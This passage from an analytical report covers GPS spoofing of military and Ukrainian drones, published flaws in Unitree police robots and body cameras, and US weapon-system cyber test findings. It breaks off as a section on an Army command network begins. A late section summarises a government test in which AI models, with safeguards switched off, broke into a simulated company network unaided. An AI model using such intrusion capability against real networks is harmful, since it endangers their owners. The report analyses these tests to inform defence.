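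The strongest objection to the Iranian account is that a CIA drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) says that Humphreys found the claim incredible for this reason. American engineers also said that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by its motion sensors. Shepard and colleagues call the claim "highly questionable", but say it could be true if jamming blocked the military signals and the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian ones. Nobody outside the programme knows whether it was programmed that way.

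The public evidence establishes that Iran obtained the aircraft, but not how it came down. A nearly intact drone suggests a controlled landing, which could result from spoofing or from an autopilot descending after a fault. Some American officials said that the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for the cameras. Iran may have the data stored on board and the United States has the records of the link, but each has reasons to keep its information secret and to prefer its own version of events. A lost link followed by a fault seems the more likely explanation, because it does not require Iran to have defeated or bypassed the military signals.

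### Ukrainian drones over NATO territory in 2026

On 7 May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia. A Ukrainian official said Russia was diverting Ukraine's drones by spoofing (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another drone, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia. Later that month Lithuania also accused Russia of diverting Ukrainian drones by spoofing.

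The most specific public evidence is Lithuania's count of 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) takes the count from Reuters. It places the transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, and says interference increases whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets. *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (Militarnyi, 2026), published by a Ukrainian outlet on 4 November, maps GPS interference along NATO's borders and also blames transmitters in Kaliningrad for affecting the drones' flight paths. A week later, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova,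 2026).

The reports' claim that Russia sends false signals in the region is well supported, since many receivers can observe them. Their claim that these signals caused particular drones to stray is plausible, because the interference and the incursions coincide. But a drone could also have strayed because jamming left it without a position, or because of a fault or a planning error. Ukraine has an interest in the spoofing explanation, since otherwise it would bear more of the blame for damaging an ally's property.

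The public evidence is weakest for the third claim, that Russia deliberately steers the drones into NATO countries. Russia would also send false signals if it only wanted to protect its ports and refineries, and some drones would then end up in neighbouring countries by accident. The Texas results suggest that hitting a particular site by spoofing alone would be difficult, although the depot may look like a chosen target. Flight data from a recovered drone could help to decide the second claim. Proving the third would also require evidence of what the people running the transmitters intended.

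### Defences and their limits

**Encrypted military signals.** The satellite transmits a code that changes according to a secret key. Receivers use the key to predict the code, which a spoofer cannot generate without the key. Since October 2006 the Pentagon has required such receivers in newly acquired unmanned systems, according to the industry association's statement to the House. Jamming can still block the signals, and a drone that then switches to civilian ones loses the protection. Humphreys told Charette that armed forces have to renew the keys every few months and keep the receivers within a trusted community. These requirements rule out most civilian users and make the receivers awkward for cheap attack drones, which regularly come down in enemy territory.

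**Authenticated civilian signals.** Wesson and Humphreys wrote in 2013 that signed civilian signals were years away. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered them as a regular service since July 2025, under the name Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA).

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short tag, computed from the data and a key that is still secret.
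2. About half a minute later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver recomputes the tag with the key and rejects the data if the two tags differ.
4. It also checks that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain in which each earlier key is the hash of the next one, K(n−1) = H(K(n)), and a digital signature vouches for the start of the chain. Anyone can check a published key against earlier ones, but nobody can work out the next key from them.

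A receiver with a roughly correct clock stops accepting new data tagged with the key before a forger can learn it. The service protects the content of the message, such as the satellite's orbit and clock data, but not the signal's arrival time, so someone who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay can still make the receiver calculate a false position. The service also does not protect a receiver that still trusts unsigned signals from other satellites.

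An aircraft can check its satellite position against inertial navigation, which computes a position from measured accelerations and turns, without any outside signal. But small errors in those measurements grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in one accelerometer produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t², which is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A sudden jump in the satellite position will stand out, but a slow shift can stay within the expected drift, as Humphreys told Charette. Many aircraft also use GPS to correct their motion sensors, so a spoofer can gradually corrupt the sensors meant to expose the false signal.

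**Comparison with the ground.** A drone can find its position by comparing camera images of the ground with stored images. The errors in this method do not build up over time, and a radio transmitter cannot change the camera's view. The method works poorly in cloud or darkness and over water, snow or unbroken forest, where there is little to match. Drones attacking at night along the Baltic coast will meet several of these conditions.

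A receiver can also measure the total radio power reaching its antenna. Humphreys told the House that a simple sensor that does this would have exposed the false signals at White Sands, though it would usually miss signals only slightly stronger than the real ones. A receiver with several antennas can detect that signals that should come from all over the sky are coming from one direction, but the extra antennas add cost and weight. Shepard and colleagues recommended that the authorities require civilian drones over 18 pounds to resist spoofing, a limit that would have exempted the helicopter they had brought down.

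### Telling false signals from a fault

An investigator needs the separate sensor readings as well as the aircraft's final position estimate. At White Sands, a log of the estimate alone could have shown a helicopter holding roughly the same altitude. The separate readings would have shown the GPS altitude rising and the flight computer reducing lift while the air pressure rose, as it does in a descent. The table lists the usual patterns, though a careful spoofer can suppress some of them.

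| Flight data | False signals | Jamming | Faulty receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of each satellite's signal | Often changes for all satellites at once | Falls until satellites disappear | May fall or fail with no outside cause |
| Total radio power at the antenna | Usually rises | Rises sharply | Usually normal |
| Satellite position | Smooth and plausible, but in conflict with other sensors | Missing or erratic | Frozen, erratic or missing |
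| Receiver's computed clock error | May jump or drift at a new rate | Not available once the position is lost | May wander, sometimes with fault codes |
| Other receivers nearby | May go wrong at the same time | Lose their position at the same time | Unaffected |

Either a false satellite signal or a damaged accelerometer can make an aircraft's satellite position conflict with its motion sensors. An altimeter, a compass or a camera can show which source is wrong. If the conflict begins as the aircraft enters an area where airliners report false positions and ends as the aircraft leaves, a broken sensor is an unlikely cause.

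Many logs contain too little data for this analysis, and a log may be lost if the aircraft burns or is captured. A drone with a working link can send a summary of the readings to its ground control station during the flight so that a copy survives, but an attack drone flying without a link cannot. If the explosion at the Latvian depot destroyed the drone's memory, investigators would have to compare its radar track with ground receivers' recordings of the false signals along its route.

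## Security flaws in police drones, robots and body cameras

Outsiders cannot examine the aircraft in the RQ-170 case, so they have only conflicting official statements to go on. Police forces mostly use commercial products, which researchers can buy or borrow and take apart. Researchers have published work on a quadcopter, several walking robots and five body cameras. This section includes body cameras, although they are not unmanned systems, because courts rely on their recordings as they do on those from drones.

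### A police quadcopter in 2016

*Exploring Security Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodday, Schmidt and Pras, 2016) described flaws in a professional quadcopter that police forces around the world used for critical operations. The manufacturer had lent the researchers the aircraft under an agreement not to name the company or the model. FedScoop reported that the drone cost $35,000 and that the equipment and software needed to hijack it cost about $40.

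The operator planned flights on a tablet, which sent commands by Wi-Fi to a box on the ground. The box relayed them to the aircraft by a radio with a range of several kilometres. The Wi-Fi encryption was breakable, but an attacker would have to be within about 100 metres to exploit it. The radio link was not encrypted, so the researchers could intercept commands, alter them and add their own. They showed this only in demonstrations with the borrowed aircraft.

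The paper does not discuss logs, but the design suggests that the tablet's logs would show only the officer's own session and orders, because an attacker on the radio link never touches the tablet. The aircraft would carry out a false command as if the officer had sent it. Comparing the tablet's logs with the aircraft's own log, if it kept one, could expose the false command.

Rodday and colleagues recommended encrypting the whole path from tablet to aircraft. The manufacturer would have had to develop the system further and update every aircraft already sold, and the paper does not report whether it agreed to. Because of the secrecy agreement, police forces could not tell from the paper whether they were flying the affected model. The researchers also thought their results applied to other manufacturers, which used the same components. The study is now ten years old, so it is weak evidence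 about the drones currently on sale.

### Unitree's walking robots

The Chinese company Unitree claims 60 per cent of worldwide sales of four-legged robots. In March 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote access service. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from AHA!, a security group that assigns official numbers to flaws, the service started whenever the robot did. Anyone with a valid access token could control the robot over the internet and reach other computers on its network. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) adds that anyone who found a public web service could see where the robots were and watch live video from those online, without logging in.

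A police force would have found no foreign login in its own records. Its firewall might have logged the robot's connection to an outside company, but this would have looked like a connection to many other internet services. Only that company or Unitree could have recorded who was using the connection.

The researchers had told Unitree of their suspicion in December 2023. Within two days of the findings being published, Unitree cancelled the known access token without announcing it. AHA! still advised owners to remove the service, because the company could issue another token at any time.

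In September 2025 the same researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners of Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids use to put their robots on Wi-Fi. All four models accepted the same built-in secret, and the set-up software could run text in the network settings as commands. Someone within Bluetooth range could therefore take complete control of a robot, though the researchers' published proof of concept only restarted one. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports their warning that an infected robot could infect others nearby.

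Since every robot accepted the same secret, a log could not have shown who used it. The most likely traces would have been an unfamiliar program or changed Wi-Fi settings, and an intruder with complete control could have deleted both.

The researchers first contacted Unitree about this flaw in May 2025. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. It then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

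INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes versions of the Go2's firmware that accept a program from anyone on the same local network. The robot stores the program and runs it when the operator presses a particular button on the controller, so a record of button presses would point an investigator to the officer rather than the intruder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warns that someone could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still trust them. When the institute published this notice in February, nobody had publicly documented a way to get such an update onto a robot.

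In May, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported that one owner, Benn Jordan, could still exploit the year-old remote access flaw and run commands through the Wi-Fi password field. The article does not give the firmware version, so Jordan's robot may have lacked the latest updates.

Unitree responded better to the researcher Olivier Laflamme, who spent about three months examining the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that Unitree's cloud service would unlock any G1's secret key for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the missing check within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid $5,000 for this and another finding. Flaws in the robot's own Bluetooth software remained, and at the end of August The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid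 Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Laflamme had tried the attack on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how well it would spread through a larger group.

A robot can also leak information without any intruder. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sent a report to outside servers every five minutes, with no notice to its owner. The report covered the robot's battery, joints, orientation and running programs. The Wire China states that the robot also sends sound and pictures to China, but the researchers wrote that they could not confirm this from their limited inspection.

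A report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds needs about 120 bits per second, but the measured traffic to one of the servers was about a million bits per second. The paper does not explain the rest. Unitree told The Wire China that it obtains no private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation.

### Which police forces have tested or bought them

In August 2025 Nottinghamshire Police in England began a trial of a robot dog with its firearms officers (Jacques, 2025, *Nottinghamshire Police firearms officers trial ‘revolutionary’ robot dog*). The BBC's *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout* reported that the trial was to last three months, that each robot cost £24,000 and that the force had no plans to arm it. The BBC did not name the maker, but the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2025) identified it as Unitree and wrote that the force had bought the robot through a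 local company. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the robot was a Go2, a model affected by the Bluetooth flaw.

The force said it knew of the security risks and was taking precautions during the trial. Unitree said newer models like this one had received a security upgrade. Both statements appeared before the researchers published the Bluetooth flaw. The flaw was still present in the firmware on 20 September, so the upgrade had not removed it. Makris said the researchers had tried to warn the police before going public and that the force had ignored them. Disabling Bluetooth would have blocked this attack, but the force did not say what its precautions were.

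Police in Pullman, Washington, bought a Unitree Go2 to search buildings and talk to people who have barricaded themselves in, according to the Lewiston Tribune. The Wire China also lists the police forces in Port St. Lucie, Florida, and Topeka, Kansas, as Unitree customers. Topeka paid $5,360 for its first robot and $4,625.50 each for two more. A Topeka police spokesman said robots from other companies, such as Boston Dynamics, were much better overall but the department couldn't afford them. Los Angeles bought a Boston Dynamics robot in 2023 for $277,918.

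*A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that more than 60 police units in the United States and Canada use Boston Dynamics' Spot. The lack of a similar list of flaws for Spot is weak evidence that it is safer. Researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because they can afford its robots, as Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum.

In July 2026 the US communications regulator banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds. Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) mentions humanoids and power inverters but not robot dogs. An import ban would not change the robots that police already own.

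### No confirmed hijacking

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an outsider has hijacked a police drone or robot. The closest is a 2015 statement by a US Department of Homeland Security official that drug traffickers were jamming and spoofing the satellite navigation of small drones on the border. The official did not identify an aircraft or flight. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) quotes a survey that reported no known major public cyberattacks on humanoids, but few police forces have humanoid robots.

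Criminals may have had little reason to attack police robots, since the robots are seldom in use and most of these methods only work from nearby. But attacks would also have left few traces in a police force's records, and an officer whose robot stopped responding would probably suspect the battery or the radio first. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence that such attacks rarely cause obvious trouble than that they rarely happen.

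### Body-camera footage without a signature

In August 2018 Josh Mitchell of the security company Nuix presented tests of five police body cameras at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. SiliconANGLE's *Researcher finds leading police body cameras can be easily hacked* (2018) lists the makers as Vievu, Patrol Eyes, Fire Cam, Digital Ally and CeeSc. On every camera except Digital Ally's, Mitchell could delete footage, or download it, edit it and put it back. Privacy International's *Security flaws in police body cameras place footage at risk* notes that putting the edited footage back left no trace.

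One reason was that the cameras did not sign their recordings. Techdirt's *Researcher Says Police Body Cameras Are An Insecure Mess* (2018) quotes Mitchell as saying, "I haven't seen a single video file that's digitally signed." A camera can sign video with a private key stored inside it, as a supplier signs a software update, which makes a later change to even one frame detectable. Without a signature, an examiner who has only the edited file may not be able to tell that it was edited.

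A signature shows which camera made a recording, but not who was wearing it or what happened before the officer started recording. An intruder who controls the camera's software might also get it to sign a false recording.

Unsigned video causes trouble even if nobody alters it, because a defendant or an officer can claim that it is fake. Campus Safety's *Security Consultant* quotes Mitchell's view that such videos can be as powerful as DNA evidence. A court can also compare a video with witnesses' accounts, radio recordings and other cameras, so Techdirt went too far in concluding that the footage "may as well be hearsay" until the makers fix the flaws. But if only one camera recorded the disputed events, the court may have nothing to compare its video with.

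In a report quoted in *Hacking Police Bodycams* (Schneier, 2018), Mitchell also warned that malware on a camera could spread to a police computer when an officer connects the two, much as portable drives probably carried malware into Creech. The tests proved that someone could alter footage, but they did not uncover any altered evidence in a real case.

Techdirt reports that the makers heard of the flaws before the talk. Axon, which bought Vievu in 2018, has since said in its security documents that its online evidence store computes a hash of each file and checks it before and after upload. This check can reveal changes made during or after upload, but not changes made on the camera before it. It is unclear how many makers now sign video on the camera.

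### Linking an action to a named officer

Armed forces can employ specialists to test a system before it enters service and can require the supplier to provide technical details, but most police forces buy a finished product and have few people who could examine it. According to *Ridealong Adventures* (2018), DEF CON's summary of Mitchell's talk, local authorities lacked the skills and budget to assess body cameras. A 2016 survey had counted 60 models. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree robots to disable Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network. A small IT department can do this, but most could not also hack the robot, which Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum was necessary "to secure it for real".

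Police must also be able to defend their records in court. The chain of custody documents who collected a piece of evidence, and who had access to it afterwards, when and why. A shared account breaks this chain. Suppose six officers use one account for their drone's cloud storage, and somebody deletes a video at 22:40. The log shows the account and the time, but not who deleted the video. The duty roster might narrow the suspects to the two officers working that evening, but a former colleague may also know the password. If each officer had an individual account, the log would at least show whose account was used, and investigators could check whether that officer's phone or access card was in use at the same time.

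If the vendor runs the cloud service, it usually holds the log too. The police must then request the log, possibly after the vendor has deleted old entries, and rely on the vendor to explain what the entries mean. The vendor's own administrators may be able to open or delete files, and a log that only they control is poor evidence of what they did. The vendor also has a stake in the outcome if the dispute is about a flaw in its product.

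Laflamme's work on the G1 shows that a robot's owner could miss the clearest early sign of an attack. Before Unitree fixed its cloud service, that sign would have been a request for the robot's key from someone else's account. Unitree's servers handled the request, so the owner could not have seen it. Even with a log of the request, Unitree might have been able to identify only a free account, which anyone could open.

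*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes detecting that evidence has been altered from establishing who is responsible. Linking the entries of a custody record by their hashes can reveal a change, though a system administrator may still be able to tamper with the record. The paper proposes digital signatures to attribute an entry to a person. These help only if each officer has a separate signing key, because a key on a card shared by a whole shift can be traced only to the shift.

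Tamper-evident records also cannot reveal edits made before the records begin. *OmniEye* (2026), a research proposal for software that analyses body-camera video, links the records of its analysis in a chain so that any later change, deletion or insertion can be detected. The chain includes a hash of the source video, but if someone edited the video before the software received it, the hash will match the edited version. For a police force whose cameras do not sign their recordings, the best substitute is to compute the hash as soon as the video leaves the camera and store it where neither the officer nor the vendor can change it.

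## US weapon tests in which intruders went unnoticed

Most police forces cannot examine the drones and robots they buy, but the US armed forces have red teams, specialists who attack new weapon systems to test them. Most of the results are secret. The fullest public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. It covers tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major weapon systems the testers examined had weaknesses that could stop a mission, and the testers often worked inside a system without its operators noticing.

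### What GAO examined

GAO read test reports on selected weapon systems, including at least one from each service. It also interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme offices, which manage the development of individual weapons. GAO chose the nine for variety, so they are not a representative sample. The review covers only major programmes, generally those expected to cost more than $480 million to develop or $2.79 billion to buy, so it leaves out small, cheap drones.

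Because flaws in particular weapons are classified, the Pentagon checked the text before publication and GAO does not name the weapons, so readers cannot tell whether any of the systems tested was an unmanned aircraft. GAO warns that each example comes from a single system, and that the developers may have fixed the flaw before the weapon entered service. GAO often mentions "multiple" tests without giving a number, so the review shows what kinds of failure occurred but not how common each was.

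### How the testers got in

In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One system limited users to the access their jobs required but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in them and log in as the administrator. The event log would have recorded this as a valid administrator login.

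Once inside, testers could often move through the whole system. One team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators were seeing and watched how they reacted to disruptions. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. On some systems, a basic scan to find out which computers and services were present caused parts to shut down. Testers had to stop one test for safety reasons after such a scan.

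Some of the flaws were already known. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Programme officials said they had worked out a solution but a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. In another test, the team exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified.

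A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to guess a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years on a system and a few hours more or less make no difference. The point is fair, and GAO kept the nine-second figure only to show how easily the team got in. The weak password still matters, because intruders with little skill can also exploit a flaw that takes only seconds.

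Some systems did better. According to one assessment, a weapon system satisfactorily kept out remote users, who had neither an account nor physical access. It did not keep out insiders, who had both, or "near-siders", who could get close to the equipment but had no account. GAO's example of a near-sider is a visitor touring a Navy ship. This weakness matters more for unmanned systems than for a ship in port, because anyone who recovers a drone that comes down in enemy territory has physical access to it for as long as they like.

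### Alarms and logs that nobody acted on

One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. GAO also describes a team that went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy", making no attempt to hide. In other tests the equipment detected the intruders, but its users did not know or did not react.

- An intrusion detection system correctly recognised a team's activity, but its warning was always red. Operators saw so many warnings that they had stopped paying attention to them.
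- A team rebooted a system, which put it out of action for a short time. The operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.
- In multiple tests, the system's logs contained the intruders' activity but the operators did not review them. One system had no written procedure for reviewing logs at all.

The tested weapon systems had recorded evidence of the intrusions and lacked only someone assigned to review it. An Army command network, by contrast, later turned out not to record its users' actions.

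The operators had some reason to dismiss the reboot. Suppose a system crashes by itself 50 times a year and an intruder causes one more crash. The chance that the intruder caused any particular crash is then 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. If the system crashed by itself only once a year, the chance would be 50 per cent, and every crash would be worth investigating. Intrusions are therefore easier to notice in more reliable systems.

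Detection did not always lead to an effective response. In one test, the operators noticed the attempts to break in and took steps to block them, but the test team easily got around these. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system. Test teams sometimes had to tell operators about an attack to test their response.

### Were the tests realistic?

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. They pointed to the protections they had installed. Some officials whose systems had failed a test questioned the result. Officials from one programme said the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from another objected that testers had asked for design details, and said a test was unrealistic if the programme office had to identify the problem areas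 for the testers.

The test organisations and NSA officials rejected this, saying that an enemy does not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information let the testers imitate a more capable opponent than they otherwise could have in the time available. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours with the system because outside circumstances cut the test short.

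The programme offices' objection partly weakens the findings about how quickly testers gained access. If the testers began with documents that an enemy would first have to steal, an hour to first access is a poor guide to how long an enemy would need. The objection is much weaker against the findings about detection because, however the testers got in, they then behaved as intruders inside a working system. Operators who miss a noisy team that had a head start will also miss a noisy team without one.

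The tests also had gaps that made the systems look safer than they were. Test teams generally imitated opponents of low to moderate skill. They did not usually attack the small controllers that run engines and valves, and the tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. One weapon used its contractor's company network, which the testers were not allowed to attack, so they could not assess the whole system. In the Quantum Systems case, the intruders were in the manufacturer's network, a route that a test with this restriction would have missed.

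### Why an alarm can be always red

GAO gives no figures for the alarm that was always red, and its settings may simply have been wrong. But a well-made detector can end up in the same state, because almost everything that happens on a network is harmless. Take an invented network with a million events a day, such as logins, messages and file transfers. Ten of them are malicious. The detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In an average day it produces

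10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real is 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1 per cent. The other 99 per cent are false, even though the detector classifies 99.9 per cent of events correctly, because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one. Even a tiny error rate among harmless events therefore produces far more false alarms than real ones. Statisticians call the share of events that are malicious the base rate, and ignoring it the base-rate fallacy.

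Catching more of the malicious events hardly helps. A detector that caught all ten would produce ten true alarms among 1,010, which is still about 1 per cent. To make an alarm as likely to be true as false, the owner has to bring the false alarms down to the number of true ones:

false alarm rate = 9.9 ÷ 999,990 ≈ 0.00001, or 0.001 per cent.

That is a hundredth of the original rate. The table shows the effect of other rates. Its last column assumes that a warning light stays red for ten minutes after each alarm and that alarms come at random times.

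| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Time the light is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% | 53% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% | 7% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the light is red practically all day with or without an intruder, so operators who ignore it lose almost no information. Training them to take it seriously would not work for long. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the day's 1,010 alarms would take 84 hours, or full-time work for eleven people on eight-hour shifts.

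One remedy is to raise an alarm only when two different detectors flag the same event. If each has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.0001 per cent of harmless events. Both will flag 98 per cent of malicious events. The operators then get about ten true alarms and one false alarm a day. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because an unusual maintenance job can trigger both detectors.

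The owner can also accept a detector that misses more events, because if the ten malicious events belong to one intrusion, the operators need to notice only one of them. A stricter detector with a 50 per cent chance of catching each event would miss all ten in only about one in 1,000 intrusions, again if its mistakes were independent. When a supplier advertises a detection rate of 99 per cent, the buyer most needs to know the false alarm rate and the number of events a day.

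### More tests, but gaps in the contracts

Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the Pentagon had better access to experts and had issued more guidance. The programmes GAO selected had also carried out or planned more cybersecurity tests during development than earlier programmes. Early tests matter because changing a design costs less than changing a finished weapon.

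Three of the five programmes GAO reviewed had awarded contracts without any cybersecurity requirements. According to Pentagon guidance, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." A contract also has to state how the government will check that the supplier has met each requirement. If it only asks for a "secure" system, a supplier can deliver one with an alarm that is always red and argue that it has met the requirement. A requirement for a maximum number of false alarms a day, measured in a test with real operators, would be much harder to dispute.

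GAO recommended that the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps write guidance on putting such requirements into contracts. The Army did so in March 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials told GAO that they expected to finish guidance for the Navy and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation. Weapons ordered in the meantime may stay in service for decades.

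### Test results published in March 2026

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the services' tests and reports on them independently to Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assesses whether 12 systems were survivable, meaning they could keep working under attack. Six were survivable, two were only partly survivable and four were not. The failures were mainly due to weaknesses against cyberattacks.

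The 50 per cent share is higher than in the previous nine years, when the office judged 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) survivable, but 12 systems are too few to establish an improvement. If the true share were still 30 per cent, six or more out of 12 would be judged survivable about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, and the assessments cover other dangers, such as jamming and chemical weapons.

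The report has more direct evidence about detection from exercises that prepare Navy ships for deployment, in which ships reported more incidents than before when red teams attacked them. DOT&E attributes the increase to specialist Navy defenders who work with the crews and distribute prepared responses before each assessment. The increase is encouraging because GAO had described a failure in which nobody was reading the warnings. But the crews may also have been more alert because they knew a test was coming. Without the number of attacks that the ships missed, nobody outside the Navy can calculate a detection rate.

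Red teams now also carry out some attacks on military networks over long periods, as a patient enemy would, instead of only during a single exercise. According to the report, cyber test teams still need more expertise in several subjects, including systems that exchange vital data by radio, which matters for unmanned systems. In the same year, the office was too short of staff to observe a cyber test of the Pentagon's cloud-based office software.

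### Fewer programmes under independent oversight

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a cut in the office's authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, though the number later rose to 45, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In his memo, he promised that the cut would save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient. In a speech that November, he defended the wider policy of buying weapons faster: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is that soldiers are also in danger if a useful weapon arrives years late.

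GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the list of programmes under the office's oversight shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, a net loss of 92. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the four years before the cut. Some of the programmes removed had finished their tests, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that the rest no longer needed its oversight. The services can still test a weapon that has left the list, but without an independent office to approve the test plan and report failures to Congress.

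The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to a central collection of test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Military Times reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. The team that runs the office's cyber assessments fared better, falling from ten positions to five but returning to nine by January 2026.

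Coverage is weakest for weapons that the services buy through a faster procedure called the middle tier of acquisition. Only 15 of about 110 such projects were on the office's list in February 2026. Staff feared that the services could use the procedure to avoid some legally required tests. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach the troops with undocumented flaws, but it did not identify any that had. A confirmed case would be hard to find because the office that might have documented the flaw would not have been involved.

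The public has also lost easy access to the results, because on 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to the watchdog group POGO. On 12 August, members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to restore the reports and pointed out that the law requires an unclassified version, in a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

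GAO left out the names of the weapons because a list of weaknesses can help an attacker. The annual reports were already unclassified versions that omitted sensitive details. On 17 August, POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the address or used a search engine, and it published copies. Removing the links therefore did little to stop a foreign intelligence service, but it made the reports harder to find for citizens and for smaller allies who buy the same weapons.

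### AI models as intruders

The testers in GAO's review were people with limited time. AI models can now do some of this work very cheaply. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes tests on a simulated company network built for practising attacks and defence. Both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

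The institute had hardened the larger network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The task was easier in other ways, because the models ran with their safeguards off and a set-up error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. No defenders were active, so the test did not measure whether the models would have been detected. They may have set off very few alarms, or hundreds that a competent team would have acted on within minutes. A company network like this one also lacks the radio links and flight computers of an unmanned system, though it may closely resemble a drone manufacturer's network.

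To measure detection, the institute would have to put defenders on the network during the attack, add a normal day's harmless traffic, and record how long they took to respond to a true alarm. If attacks became easier to carry out and malicious events on the invented network rose from 10 to 100 a day, about 9 per cent of the alarms would be real instead of 1 per cent. The defenders would have more reason to believe an alarm, but they would still have 1,000 false ones to check each day and ten times as many real ones to find among them.

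## An Army command network that did not record its users' actions

The test teams in GAO's 2018 review often left traces in event logs that nobody read. In September 2025, the US Army's chief technology officer said that the prototype of a new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), did not log its users' actions, which is a more basic fault than leaving logs unread.

### What the network does

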